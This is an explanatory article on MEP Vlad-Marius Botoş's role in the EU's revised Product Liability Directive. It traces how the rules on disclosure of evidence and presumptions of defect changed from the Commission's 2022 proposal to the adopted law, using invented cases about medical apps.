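# Vlad-Marius Botoş and the burden of proof in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive

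## Why defects were hard to prove, and what the Commission proposed in 2022

Vlad-Marius Botoş is a Romanian politician of the Save Romania Union who sat in the European Parliament with the liberal Renew Europe group from 10 November 2020 to 16 July 2024. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, sets the terms on which people in the EU can claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software. Parliament's committees for the internal market and for legal affairs handled the bill jointly, and the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive* (2023) lists Botoş and Pascal Arimont as co-rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position and negotiate it. The law's contentious rules on evidence came from the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, rather than from the rapporteurs. The Commission's proposal of September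 2022 already included a power for courts to order companies to hand over evidence and a set of presumptions in favour of people who cannot prove a defect.

### What a claimant had to prove

The older law is Council Directive 85/374/EEC, the 1985 Directive. It still governs products placed on the market or put into service before 9 December 2026, the date from which the new rules apply. Its central idea is liability without fault, or strict liability: a producer whose defective product injures someone owes compensation even if the producer was careful throughout. Under the general liability rules of most countries a victim has to show that somebody was negligent or intended harm, and the Commission, when it proposed the Directive in 1976, thought that this would be nearly impossible against a manufacturer. Claims based on fault continue to exist alongside the Directive. (The Commission tried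 to ease those too, where AI was involved, in a separate AI Liability Directive that it has since withdrawn.)

The claimant, the person seeking compensation, no longer had to prove fault but still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Damage meant death, personal injury, or harm worth more than €500 to property in private use. A product was defective if it lacked the safety a person was entitled to expect, given how the producer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it and when it came onto the market. The claimant bore the burden of proof for all three, so a judge who remained unsure about any of them had to reject the claim. National law set the standard of proof, meaning how sure the judge had to be.

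Defects in mechanical products could be reasonably easy to prove. The European Commission's *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018), a periodic report on the 1985 Directive, describes the case of a motorcyclist whose front brakes seized without warning on a two-year-old, well-maintained motorcycle. The rider did not have to identify a particular design or manufacturing error, or explain how it had arisen. The court inferred that the brakes were defective from expert evidence that other motorcycles of the same type did not have the problem.

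Defects in software are harder to prove. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) gives the example of a medically approved smartwatch app that should raise an alarm when the wearer's heartbeat becomes irregular, but fails to. Suppose, going beyond the Commission's example, that the app relies on machine learning, so its rule for telling a dangerous rhythm from a harmless one comes from training on thousands of past recordings and was never written down by a programmer. If the wearer has a stroke, they have the watch, a hospital file and the knowledge that no alarm sounded, while the manufacturer has the training recordings, the test results, the threshold it chose for the alarm and perhaps a log of what the sensor picked up at the time.

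A court would need that material, because no detector catches everything and a single miss does not make a product defective. Even with it, the wearer would struggle to prove a defect. The model is a large set of numbers, and no single one corresponds to the mistake, so the wearer would have to pay an expert to test it. The wearer would also have to prove that an alarm would have brought treatment in time.

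### How strong the evidence of a problem was

The Commission's case for reform relied on the finding that problems with proving the defect and its link to the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims. But the same research found that around 60% of claims succeeded. Both figures come from the Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018), which drew on an outside contractor's study of the years 2000 to 2016. The 2022 impact assessment repeats them without a new count.

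Of the 798 claims, 476 succeeded, which gives the 60%. The 53% does not conflict with this, because it is the share of rejected claims that failed for lack of proof of either the defect or its link to the damage. The evaluation does not state how many rejections the 53% is based on. If all 322 unsuccessful claims were included, failures of proof defeated about 170 of them, or roughly one in five of all claims brought.

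The 798 claims are themselves a shaky foundation. They amount to fewer than fifty a year across 28 countries. A network of lawyers collected them from whatever databases each country had, and the main French ones do not list first-instance decisions. Out-of-court settlements were mostly confidential. The European Commission warned in the evaluation that the count probably understated the real volume of claims. (The impact assessment attributes the same 798 to the EU's 27 present members, although the evaluation covered 28.)

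More importantly, both percentages leave out people who gave up because a lawyer told them they could never prove a defect. A success rate of 60% is therefore compatible with a burden of proof that keeps many good claims out of court. The 53%, by contrast, presumably includes some claimants who lost because the product was sound, which is the correct result. The figures show where losing claims most often failed, but not how many of them deserved to win.

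They also provide little information about digital products. The contractor found only one case involving newer technology, in Bulgaria, where a claimant sought about €800 for information lost from a storage device. The claimant could not prove that the information had been on the disk before it failed, or what the loss had cost. None of the presumptions the Commission later proposed would have helped, because the claimant had failed to prove damage. The evaluation reached no robust conclusions about software or autonomous systems.

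In the public consultation, 135 of 139 consumer groups, NGOs and members of the public thought that technical complexity made it difficult, to a large or very large extent, to prove liability, compared with 45 of 101 business respondents. Industry associations did not really deny the difficulty, but argued that national courts could already deal with it.

National law and EU case law already gave claimants some help with proof. The contractor for the impact assessment found some rules on disclosure of evidence in 23 of the 24 member states for which it had data, the exception being the Czech Republic. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective because it belonged to a series with a potential defect, without proof that the individual device had one. In 2017, in a case about a vaccine and multiple sclerosis, it accepted national rules that let a judge infer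 a defect and a causal link from sufficiently strong circumstantial evidence, even without conclusive scientific evidence.

But the help a claimant could expect depended on the country. A Swedish claimant could request any document, while a German or Italian one had to name the specific document wanted, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the company's files. The penalties for refusing also differed. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group to write guidance on the existing law, but its members could not agree on several issues, including how far courts might use presumptions. The guidance was never finished, and legislation followed.

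### Articles 8 and 9 of the proposal

The Commission published its proposal on 28 September 2022. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces the articles. Article 8 covers disclosure and Article 9 covers the burden of proof. They became Articles 9 and 10 in the adopted law.

Under Article 8, a claimant first had to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court could then order the defendant company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Only the claimant could request this. The court had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, weighing the interests of both sides and of third parties, especially where confidential information and trade secrets were concerned. If a trade secret had to be disclosed, the court could take measures to keep it confidential during the proceedings.

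Article 9 restated the old rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, then added rebuttable presumptions. Under such a presumption, a court accepts a fact as proved once certain other facts are established, unless the other side disproves it.

| Situation before the court | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant has not complied with an obligation to disclose evidence | Defectiveness |
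| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred | Defectiveness |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defectiveness |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | Causal link |
| Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the product contributed to the damage, and a defect or its causal role is likely | Defectiveness, causal link, or both |

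The first row of the table shows how Article 8 would be enforced. If a company withheld its test data, the court would presume that the product was defective, even though the data might have shown otherwise. Damage is not in the right-hand column, so the claimant would always have to prove it in full.

The last row, Article 9(4), is the complexity presumption, which someone in the smartwatch wearer's position would need most. The judge first had to find that the claimant faced "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then had to show, with "sufficiently relevant evidence", that the product had contributed to the damage, and also that the product was likely to be defective, that its defectiveness was a likely cause of the damage, or both. The defendant could dispute that the difficulties were excessive or that the defect or causal link was likely.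 If it lost on both, it could still try to rebut the presumption itself.

How much the presumption would have helped claimants depends on the meaning of "likely", which the articles do not define. It would have added little in legal systems where courts accept a fact once it is more probable than not, because a claimant who can show that a defect is likely has, on an ordinary reading of the word, nearly proved it already. It would have helped much more where judges require something closer to certainty. The rule was meant to even out national differences, but it could therefore have been more useful in some countries than in others.

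The requirement of contribution can also be hard to meet. It is easy to satisfy when a robot strikes someone, but much harder when an app failed to give a warning. To show that the missing warning contributed to a stroke, the wearer must prove most of the causal link, which the presumption was supposed to help establish.

### Why the Commission did not reverse the burden

A more drastic option was to reverse the burden of proof, so that the company would have to prove from the start that its product was not defective or did not cause the damage. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wanted this, especially for complex products. In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared the reversal with the milder package of disclosure and presumptions, and estimated the yearly effects of each relative to leaving the law unchanged.

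| Estimated yearly increase, € million | Disclosure and presumptions | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to victims | 0.20 to 43.54 | 0.99 to 217.70 |
| Product liability insurance | 14.35 to 28.71 | 41.73 to 83.46 |
| Legal costs | 0.41 to 1.02 | 6.90 to 16.96 |

These ranges are too wide to support much of a conclusion. At the top end, reversing the burden of proof gives victims five times as much extra compensation for roughly three times the extra cost. At the bottom end, it gets them less than a million euros at an extremely high cost. The Commission presented the numbers as orders of magnitude and acknowledged large gaps in the data. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rated this one "positive with reservations" in its opinion, *Impact assessment / Product Liability Directive*.

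The Commission decided against reversing the burden of proof on grounds of fairness and innovation. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), which reproduces the Commission's reasoning, a reversal would expose manufacturers to significantly higher liability risks and could hamper innovation, leaving consumers with higher prices and less choice. This reasoning reflects an older bargain, strongly defended by industry in the consultation, in which producers accept liability without fault and claimants in return carry the burden of proof. The argument is that if claimants no longer carried that burden, companies would face speculative lawsuits that they could end only by proving a negative.

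That is a reasonable objection to reversing the burden for all products, including garden chairs and kettles, but a weaker one to a reversal confined to complex products. The Commission never estimated the cost of that narrower reversal. The option it rejected covered all producers and would also have extended time limits and abolished the development risk defence, which protects a company when nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The Commission also considered easing proof only for selected technologies, but sensibly dismissed the idea because an AI-enabled toothbrush may be simple and a chemical may be complex. Technical complexity was evidently a usable criterion, though, since Article 9(4) depends on it.

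The proposal then went to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit. An EU directive becomes law when both approve the same text, usually after negotiating over each other's amendments. Each member state must then write the directive into its own national law, a step called transposition.

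## Botoş's draft and Parliament's position in 2023

On 31 January 2023, Parliament appointed Botoş as co-rapporteur for the internal market committee and Arimont, a Belgian from the centre-right European People's Party, as co-rapporteur for the legal affairs committee. They set out their views on the evidence rules in an explanatory statement at the back of the committees' report of 12 October 2023. The statement refers throughout to "the Co-Rapporteurs", so it does not distinguish Botoş's views from Arimont's.

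The statement contradicts the preceding amendments on the most important point, which is when a court should presume a defect. The co-rapporteurs wrote that a defect had to be "highly likely", but under the amendments it was enough that one was "possible".

### The co-rapporteurs' starting point

Botoş and Arimont accepted that injured people and manufacturers could share the burden of proof more fairly in technically complex cases, but they opposed a general reversal. They did not argue the point at length, but elsewhere in the statement they warned that overburdening companies would lead to fewer innovative products, higher prices and less choice, which is essentially the Commission's argument against a reversal.

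They supported court-ordered disclosure where necessary and proportionate, but only for evidence "without which the claimant is unable to prove the claim". Taken literally, this is narrower than the Commission's Article 8, which did not require the claimant's case to depend on the evidence requested. They also wanted special protection for confidential information and trade secrets.

The presumption they described would have been much harder to use than the Commission's, under which a defect or its causal role had to be "likely". The co-rapporteurs wanted both to be highly likely, and in return the court would ease only the proof of defectiveness. It could have helped only in countries where judges demand something near certainty. (The sentence is muddled, since it asks when a court can "plausibly" presume that something was highly likely, and it probably should not be read as closely as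 an article of law.)

The explanatory statement probably dates from the co-rapporteurs' draft report of spring 2023. In it, they reject compensation for lost or corrupted data because other EU laws already cover it, yet Amendment 68 in the same document provides for such compensation. Most likely, nobody revised the statement after the political groups reached a compromise. The draft came before the 387 amendments from committee members, which Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*, an online record of the bill's passage, dates to 4 May 2023. An explanatory statement describes aims rather than legal wording, so it does not settle whether the draft's version of Article 9(4) used the words "highly likely".

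### How "possible" replaced "likely"

The committees first discussed the bill on 2 March 2023. Table.Media's *Product liability* (2023), published the next day, reported that two groups on the left, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the Greens, wanted to reverse the burden of proof because they thought consumers could not otherwise obtain justice over technically complex products. Commission representatives had again explained to Parliament why they had not proposed this.

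René Repasi, a German Socialist, was one of the bill's shadow rapporteurs, the members who negotiate on it for their political groups. Parltrack's *Activities of René REPASI related to 2022/0302(COD)* lists an amendment under which claimants would have had to prove only their damage. The court would have presumed the defect and the causal link unless the defendant disproved them. The justification, given in a new recital (an explanatory paragraph before a directive's articles), was the Commission's finding that failures of proof accounted for 53% of rejected claims, which is weak support for reversing the burden of proof for every product.

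Repasi also proposed a milder version that would have shifted the burden once the claimant established facts from which a court could presume a defect or a causal link. Other amendments under Repasi's name deleted recital 35, where the Commission had explained that, to avoid reversing the burden of proof, it required claimants to show likelihood.

The text that the two committees adopted on 9 October 2023 still required claimants to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link under Article 9(1). But the committees deleted recital 35 and, in Amendments 94 to 97, rewrote the complexity presumption in Article 9(4).

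| What the claimant must show | Commission, 2022 | Co-rapporteurs' statement | Committees, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product contributed to the damage | Yes | Not mentioned | Possible |
| The product was defective | Likely | Highly likely | Possible |
| The defect caused the damage | Likely | Highly likely | Possible |
| Whether both defect and causal role are needed | One or both, depending on the difficulty | Both | One or both, depending on the difficulty |
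| Quality of evidence | "Sufficiently relevant" | Not mentioned | "Relevant" |

The difference in the first row would have mattered a great deal to someone like the smartwatch wearer. The Commission's text required proof that the missing alarm contributed to the stroke, while the committees' text required only that it might have contributed.

The word "possible" seems unlikely to have excluded many claims unless judges had been strict about what counted as relevant evidence, since almost any app that misses a dangerous heart rhythm might be defective. The main limit was the requirement that the claimant face excessive difficulties, and the committees gave companies some help with it. The court had to take account of what disclosure had already produced, and a company could defeat the presumption by showing that the claimant had enough evidence to prove the case in the ordinary way. However,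 the committees kept the Commission's rule that claimants need only argue, not prove, that their difficulties are excessive.

Once a claimant got past that filter, the company would have had to prove that its product was not defective or had not caused the damage. For complex products, this comes close to reversing the burden of proof, and it is roughly the option whose cost the Commission never estimated.

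At least one report misstated the new test. *EU Legislative Update on the New Product Liability Directive* (2023), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, correctly described a threshold lowered from "likely" to "possible". But Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position* reported that, for complex products, the defendant would have to prove it "highly probable" that the product was defective and had caused the damage, which would mean proving the claimant's case. The phrase may come from the explanatory statement. If so, the error is an early example of the confusion caused by printing two tests in one document.

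### Who got what in the compromise

The S&D Group claimed credit for making proof easier in complex cases. In its press release on the vote, *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, its Portuguese shadow rapporteur, Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, said that the group had "secured an agreement" to do so. She gave the example of software that malfunctions while helping a driver to park. If the driver proved that the software might have been defective and that it caused the accident, the court would presume the defect and the causal link. The amendment was slightly more favourable to the driver than this example suggests, because it required proof only that the software might have contributed to the accident, not that it caused it.

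The claim of credit is plausible, since the Socialists had asked for more and the final text moved in their direction. The committees voted 33 to 2 in favour, but the co-rapporteurs might have needed a deal because their own two groups cast only 17 of the 35 votes, one short of a majority. The Socialists, the Greens and the Left together cast 12. Agence Europe counted seven compromise amendments. The co-rapporteurs also gave way on lost data, so the easier test may have been part of a larger bargain, though it is unclear who conceded the word "possible" and what they got in return.

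The recitals show signs of the bargaining. Repasi had cited only the 53% figure, but the committees' version of recital 30 also includes the Commission's other finding, that around 60% of claims succeeded. The recital can be read as saying either that the old law failed claimants or that it mostly worked.

The S&D Group also described resistance from a "right-wing block" to covering all types of software. In an amendment of 4 May 2023, Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, proposed excluding standalone software and "new innovative software" from liability, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)*. Jurzyca voted against the final text, as did Miroslav Radačovský, a member without a group.

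In a minority position attached to the committees' report, Jurzyca and a Polish colleague, Kosma Złotowski, argued that the Commission's own evaluation had found the 1985 Directive effective on the whole, and that its impact assessment neither explained the scale of the problem clearly nor analysed the net effect of the solution. The criticism is fair, given how thin the Commission's evidence was. They also objected to a "reversal of the burden of proof rule". That is a wrong description of the whole bill, but a reasonable one of what Article 9(4) would have done for complex products.

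### Changes to disclosure and the other presumptions

The committees gave companies more in Article 8, on disclosure of evidence, by letting defendants ask the court to order the claimant to disclose evidence too. Inside Global Tech called this a "rebalancing effort". For the smartwatch wearer, it might mean handing over the watch and medical records, which the manufacturer would need to argue that the stroke had another cause. A company that withheld evidence still faced a presumption that its product was defective, while the committees created no corresponding presumption against a claimant.

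Companies also gained some protection from broad requests. When deciding whether disclosure was necessary and proportionate, courts would have to consider the need to prevent "non-specific searches" for information unlikely to be relevant. This was meant to stop claimants from demanding a company's entire archive in the hope of finding something useful. But it could also have reinforced the difficulty claimants already faced in Germany and Italy, because the amendment did not specify how precise a request had to be.

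The Commission's proposal let courts keep trade secrets confidential during a case. The committees required courts to do so, both during the case and after it ended. They also removed "confidential information" from the interests that Article 8 singled out, leaving only trade secrets, even though the co-rapporteurs' statement had called for special protection for both. The effect may have been small, because courts still had to consider the legitimate interests of everyone concerned.

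The most useful disclosure amendment for claimants was probably a duty to present evidence without undue delay and in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner". Its wording closely follows an amendment Parltrack lists for Repasi. Without such a duty, the maker of the smartwatch app could comply by handing over the model's raw numbers and thousands of unlabelled recordings. It is less clear what would count as an easily understandable account of a machine-learning model, because its developers may not be able to explain why it missed a particular heartbeat.

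Repasi had also wanted to let courts order disclosure for people still deciding whether to sue. The committees did not adopt this, and left national rules on disclosure before trial untouched. In a country without such rules, injured people would have to start a case, and risk legal costs, before seeing any of the company's evidence. Disclosure at that stage would do little for those whose lawyers advise them not to sue because they have no proof.

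Under Amendment 93, the court would also presume a causal link if someone had already proved that another product from the same production series was defective. This is odd, because a defect in one pacemaker is a reason to suspect others in the series, but weak evidence that a particular pacemaker caused a particular patient's injury. In its 2015 pacemaker ruling, the Court of Justice had used the series to establish the defect, and the committees kept a recital to the same effect. A claimant might therefore have used the series to establish both the defect and the causal link, without showing that the injury was of a kind the defect typically causes. The company could still have rebutted the presumption. The committees did not define "production series", and if courts had treated all copies of a software version as one series, the amendment could have had a very wide effect on software.

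The committees made one of the other presumptions slightly harder to use. The Commission had proposed that a court should presume a defect if the damage was caused by an obvious malfunction during normal use or under ordinary circumstances. The committees narrowed normal use to use "as intended by the manufacturer". The change was probably minor, because claimants could still rely on ordinary circumstances.

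### Botoş's claim of balance

Botoş commented on the vote separately from Arimont at least twice. Agence Europe quotes him as saying that the negotiators had integrated "all the key elements" that mattered to the political groups. This account of how the text came about fits the evidence fairly well, although Jurzyca and Złotowski would not have agreed.

The other statement appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*, a reprint of Parliament's press release. Botoş said that the text balanced citizens' interests with legal clarity for companies "regarding software and the loss and corruption of data". His claim does not mention the burden of proof, though it is easy to mistake for a defence of the whole bill.

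Parliament's committees covered software in general but exempted free and open-source software unless the supplier charged for it or used personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. They also exempted small software companies where another business was liable for the same damage. They allowed compensation for lost data only if the data was private and the loss exceeded €1,000, so the Bulgarian claimant who had sought about €800 for lost information would still have received nothing.

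The rules on proof are harder to describe as balanced. Companies gained mainly procedural protections, such as limits on broad requests and stronger confidentiality, while claimants had to prove much less. Compared with the Commission's proposal, the committees' text clearly favoured claimants in complex cases. That may have been the right choice, given how little a claimant can find out about a machine-learning system, but it was far from the position Botoş and Arimont had set out together.

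Botoş made one specific remark about proof, which was that people could get help from consumer protection agencies "in building their case to obtain damages". The amendments only partly support this. A new Article 5b would have required member states to ensure that consumer authorities gave people information and "tailored guidance" on claiming compensation. Help with gathering evidence appeared only in recital 30, which left member states to decide whether to empower consumer bodies to represent consumers' interests in that process.

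Even so, the idea addressed a problem that the presumptions did not. Claimants have to show that their claim is plausible before a court will order disclosure, and someone with only a watch and a hospital file may need help to do this.

Arimont, too, described the text as a balance between an effective instrument for victims and legal certainty for companies. BRF, a German-language Belgian broadcaster, reported the vote as the adoption of Arimont's proposals, another reason not to treat the October text as Botoş's work alone. The full Parliament then confirmed the committees' decision to open negotiations, and the "possible" test became its opening position in talks with the Council.

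## The rules as adopted, and how a claim would run

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 14 December 2023, in which Parliament gave up the word "possible". Under the agreed complexity presumption, a claimant had to show that a defect or its causal role was "likely", as the Commission had proposed. The adopted rules still help claimants somewhat more than the Commission's would have, partly because of changes the member states had made.

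The two committees approved the deal by 40 votes to 2 on 22 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024). The full Parliament adopted it on 12 March by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. Parltrack's roll call lists several abstentions in the European Conservatives and Reformists group and one Slovak vote against, presumably Jurzyca's. IEU Monitoring's *EU Parliament Agenda on 11 March 2024* (2024) puts the debate on the evening before the vote. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) for 12 March lists only the vote on this bill, with no explanations of vote.

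Botoş commented on both occasions in Parliament's press releases. In the first, *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*, Botoş said that all Europeans should have the same rights to compensation, but that the revision had to be "done carefully, to ensure a balance and encourage innovation". After the March vote, in a release that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, Botoş said the aim had been "to relieve the burden on victims of defective products" while giving companies clarity. The phrase about relieving the burden is the closest either statement comes to the rules on proof, but it could equally refer to other changes, such as the end of the €500 threshold for property damage. Botoş did not mention the return to "likely" in either statement, although that change brought the law closer to the position Botoş and Arimont had set out together.

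### What Parliament won and lost

The member states had settled their position on 14 June 2023, four months before the committees voted. That position appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023). The European Parliament's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023), the negotiators' working table, sets the competing versions side by side.

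| Point | Parliament's committees | Council | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect or causal link in complex cases | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Product's contribution to the damage | Possible | No separate requirement | No separate requirement |
| Source of the excessive difficulties | Technical or scientific complexity | "In particular" such complexity | "In particular" such complexity |
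| Causal link presumed if another product in the series was defective | Yes | No | No |
| Obvious malfunction during | Use as the manufacturer intended | Reasonably foreseeable use | Reasonably foreseeable use |
| Disclosure by the claimant | Yes | No | Yes, if the defendant shows a need |
| Understandable presentation of evidence | A duty | No rule | The court may require it |

The Council removed the separate requirement of contribution, which would help someone like the smartwatch wearer, for whom it is now enough that the defect was a likely cause. The words "in particular" also help claimants because they allow for difficulties caused by something other than complexity.

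The adopted directive leaves out Parliament's presumption of a causal link for products from the same series, which was probably right. A recital still lets a court use the series to establish the defect, but the claimant must establish the causal link another way.

The adopted directive also offers less of the help from consumer agencies that Botoş had welcomed in October 2023. It drops the committees' article on "tailored guidance". Recital 28 only calls it important for member states to ensure that consumer authorities give people the relevant information. A recital can guide a court's interpretation, but it does not itself create a duty.

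### How a claimant gets the evidence

In an invented case, a woman with diabetes has an app that reads her glucose sensor and uses machine learning to recommend insulin doses. The company put the app on the market in 2027, so the revised Directive applies. For months the app has recommended between 5 and 7 units with dinner, but one evening it recommends 14. She injects them, her blood sugar drops sharply and she spends four nights in hospital. She claims €6,200, made up of €4,800 in lost earnings and €1,400 in medical bills. The company replies that the dose suited that evening's readings and that she probably ate less than she had told the app.

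Article 9 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) governs what evidence each side can obtain from the other. The woman must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her earlier doses, the hospital record and a screenshot of the recommendation would probably be enough. She must also have started a case already, because the Directive leaves disclosure before trial to national law.

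The company must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which here would include the sensor readings, the log of the recommendation and the results of tests on similar patients. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extend this to documents that a company has to create by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. The woman could therefore ask for a table of the doses the app recommended to other users with similar readings, even if no such table existed. She probably could not use this rule to make the company run new experiments on the model, since these would generate evidence rather than organise it.

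Disclosure must also be necessary and proportionate. The judge weighs the interests of both sides and of third parties, including the other users whose health data would appear in the table. A sensible judge might order the company to remove their names, and might refuse a request for every complaint about every product the company sells. Parliament's warning against "non-specific searches" moved from the article to recital 42.

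But under recital 43, national law determines how specific a disclosure request must be. Sweden may therefore remain less strict than countries such as Germany and Italy, which is a serious gap. National law also governs disclosure by third parties, which would matter if a supplier held the app's logs and the company couldn't access them.

The company may object that its logs would reveal how the model works. Under Article 9(5), the court can protect trade secrets on a party's reasoned request or on its own initiative, both during the case and afterwards. Recital 45 lists the minimum measures, such as redacting documents or limiting who may read them or attend hearings. The court also considers confidentiality when it decides what disclosure is proportionate, so secrecy can narrow a disclosure order but does not give the company an automatic right to refuse.

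If the logs are thousands of lines of unexplained numbers, the woman can ask the court to require an "easily accessible and easily understandable" version. Parliament had wanted to make this a duty, but under the adopted Article 9(6), the court may require it only if the cost and effort are proportionate for the party presenting the evidence. A large manufacturer would struggle to object to labelling its columns, while a developer with three employees might have a better argument against writing a long technical guide.

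The company can also request evidence if it shows that it needs the evidence to counter the claim. It might ask for the woman's meal diary and the exercise data on her phone. The Directive attaches no presumption to a claimant's refusal to disclose evidence, although recital 43 leaves other sanctions to national law.

### What the court presumes

Article 10 keeps the old rule on what a claimant must prove. As in the Commission's proposal, no presumption covers damage, so the woman needs pay slips and bills for the full €6,200. For the other things she must prove, the Directive offers several alternatives to ordinary proof, and Article 10(5) lets the company rebut any resulting presumption.

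If the app breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes it was defective. Recital 46 applies this to products that lack a legally required logging function, so keeping no records will not always protect a company. The presumption looks hard to rebut, because Article 7 already defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety the law requires.

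The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes. An app's recommendation of 140 units of insulin might qualify, but 14 units would be harder to call an obvious malfunction, since the company could argue that the model was reacting to a steep rise in glucose. Even after an obvious malfunction, the company could try to prove that the product was not defective and that, for instance, the user had tampered with it.

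Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under Recital 47, courts should judge this primarily from similar cases. That works better for an old and common type of product than for a new app, for which there may be no similar cases. The company could rebut the presumption by proving another cause, such as an unrelated illness.

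### If the company withholds its logs

Suppose the company is required to disclose its logs and refuses. The court must presume that the app was defective, but not that the defect caused the woman's collapse. If she cannot establish the causal link, she still loses.

She could argue that dangerously low blood sugar is typical of an app that recommends too much insulin. The company might answer that the court has presumed only that the app was defective, without identifying a particular defect to compare with the injury. She would reply that the excessive dose is the only defect at issue. Her argument seems better, since otherwise a company could weaken the causal claim by concealing what went wrong.

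Her other route is the complexity presumption in Article 10(4), which can cover the causal link too. It applies where the claimant faces excessive difficulties "despite the disclosure of evidence", so a company that disclosed nothing might argue that this condition had not been met. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, because it would leave claimants worse off when companies refuse to cooperate.

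The company can still try to prove that the app was safe. Its best evidence would presumably be the logs it withheld, and national procedure would determine whether it could produce them late.

### If the logs settle nothing

Now suppose the company discloses everything. The logs confirm the readings and the dose, but they do not show why the model chose 14 units. The model recommended between 6 and 15 units to other users with similar readings, and the experts disagree about whether that range is acceptable. Because the company did not refuse to disclose evidence, the court has no reason to presume a defect on that ground.

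The woman can turn to Article 10(4), first arguing that proving the defect is excessively difficult. Under Recital 48, courts should consider, among other things, whether the product is complex, whether it uses machine learning and how hard the data are to analyse. As in the earlier texts, she only has to argue the difficulty, and under the recital she also need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics. This concession is important because explaining exactly why the model was hard to understand would require much of the expert analysis she lacks.

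The company can dispute the difficulty, perhaps by showing that a routine test would settle the question. If it fails, she still has to show that a defect is likely. Once she has done both, the judge must presume the defect. (Parliament's press release said that a court "may" do so, which understates the rule.)

To see how much the word "likely" matters, suppose the hospital evidence proves that the 14 units caused the collapse, and only the defect is in doubt. An expert whom the court believes puts the chance of a defect at 60% in one version of the case and 15% in another. Here, "highly likely" means about 90%, "likely" means more than 50%, and "possible" means anything more than a remote chance. The law sets no percentages, so these figures are only illustrative.

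| Test | 60% chance of a defect | 15% chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly likely", the co-rapporteurs' statement | No presumption | No presumption |
| "Likely", the adopted law | Defect presumed | No presumption |
| "Possible", the committees' text | Defect presumed | Defect presumed |

Whether she wins also depends on the national standard of proof. In a country where judges accept whatever is more probable than not, 60% is enough without a presumption, so she would win under all three tests. Where judges demand near certainty, she would lose under "highly likely" but win under "likely", because the company would then have to prove that the app was sound, and a 40% chance would not be enough.

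At 15%, she loses everywhere under the adopted law. Under the committees' text the court would have presumed a defect, but in the first country the company could have rebutted it with the same expert's evidence, since there was an 85% chance that the app was sound. In the second country, even 85% might not have been enough, and the company would have paid €6,200 for an app that was probably safe. (This assumes that a company must disprove a defect to the same standard that the country applies to other facts. The Directive does not say.)

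In a hundred such cases in the stricter country, each with a 60% chance that a defect caused the injury, the "likely" test compensates sixty people injured by a defect and forty who were not, whereas "highly likely" would have left all hundred with nothing. At 15%, the "possible" test would have compensated fifteen people injured by a defect and eighty-five who were not. On these figures, "likely" looks like a reasonable compromise, though it would leave a claimant with a 45% chance with nothing.

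### Doubts about the wording

The Directive still does not define "likely". According to recital 48, the usual national standard "often calls for a high degree of probability", which would undermine the right to compensation in complex cases, so "likely" must mean less than that. Where the ordinary national standard is already more probable than not, the presumption adds almost nothing unless "likely" can mean a probability below 50%, as it arguably does when a doctor lists several likely causes of an illness.

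The Court of Justice could eventually give the word one meaning for the whole EU. The help would still be unequal, because recital 42 leaves the ordinary standard of proof to national law, but that is a reasonable result if the aim is to bring countries' rules closer together.

A court can presume the defect and the causal link together, since Article 10(4) includes the words "or both". Recital 48 suggests that a claimant who struggles to prove both must show that each is likely, because it requires a likely defect where the defect is hard to prove and a likely causal link where that link is hard to prove. The word "or" in Article 10(4) might still be read to let such a claimant have both presumed after showing that either one is likely.

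Combining uncertainty about the defect with uncertainty about its effect is harder. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the app was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the collapse. Each step is likely on its own, but the chance that a defect caused the collapse is only 36%. The wording allows a court to assess the causal link on the assumption that there was a defect, in which case the woman gets both presumptions. It also allows the court to ask whether a defect probably caused her injury, in which case her claim fails. The first reading favours claimants and fits the recital's separate treatment of the two difficulties, but it would sometimes make a company pay when a defect in its product probably did not cause the injury.

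Articles 9 and 10 contain no rule on who pays for the expert, so that depends on national rules on legal costs. If an analysis of the app cost €5,000, the woman might sensibly give up a claim worth €6,200, however favourable the presumptions were. She could argue that the cost is an excessive difficulty, since complexity is only the main example of one in Article 10(4), but she would still need some evidence that a defect was likely.

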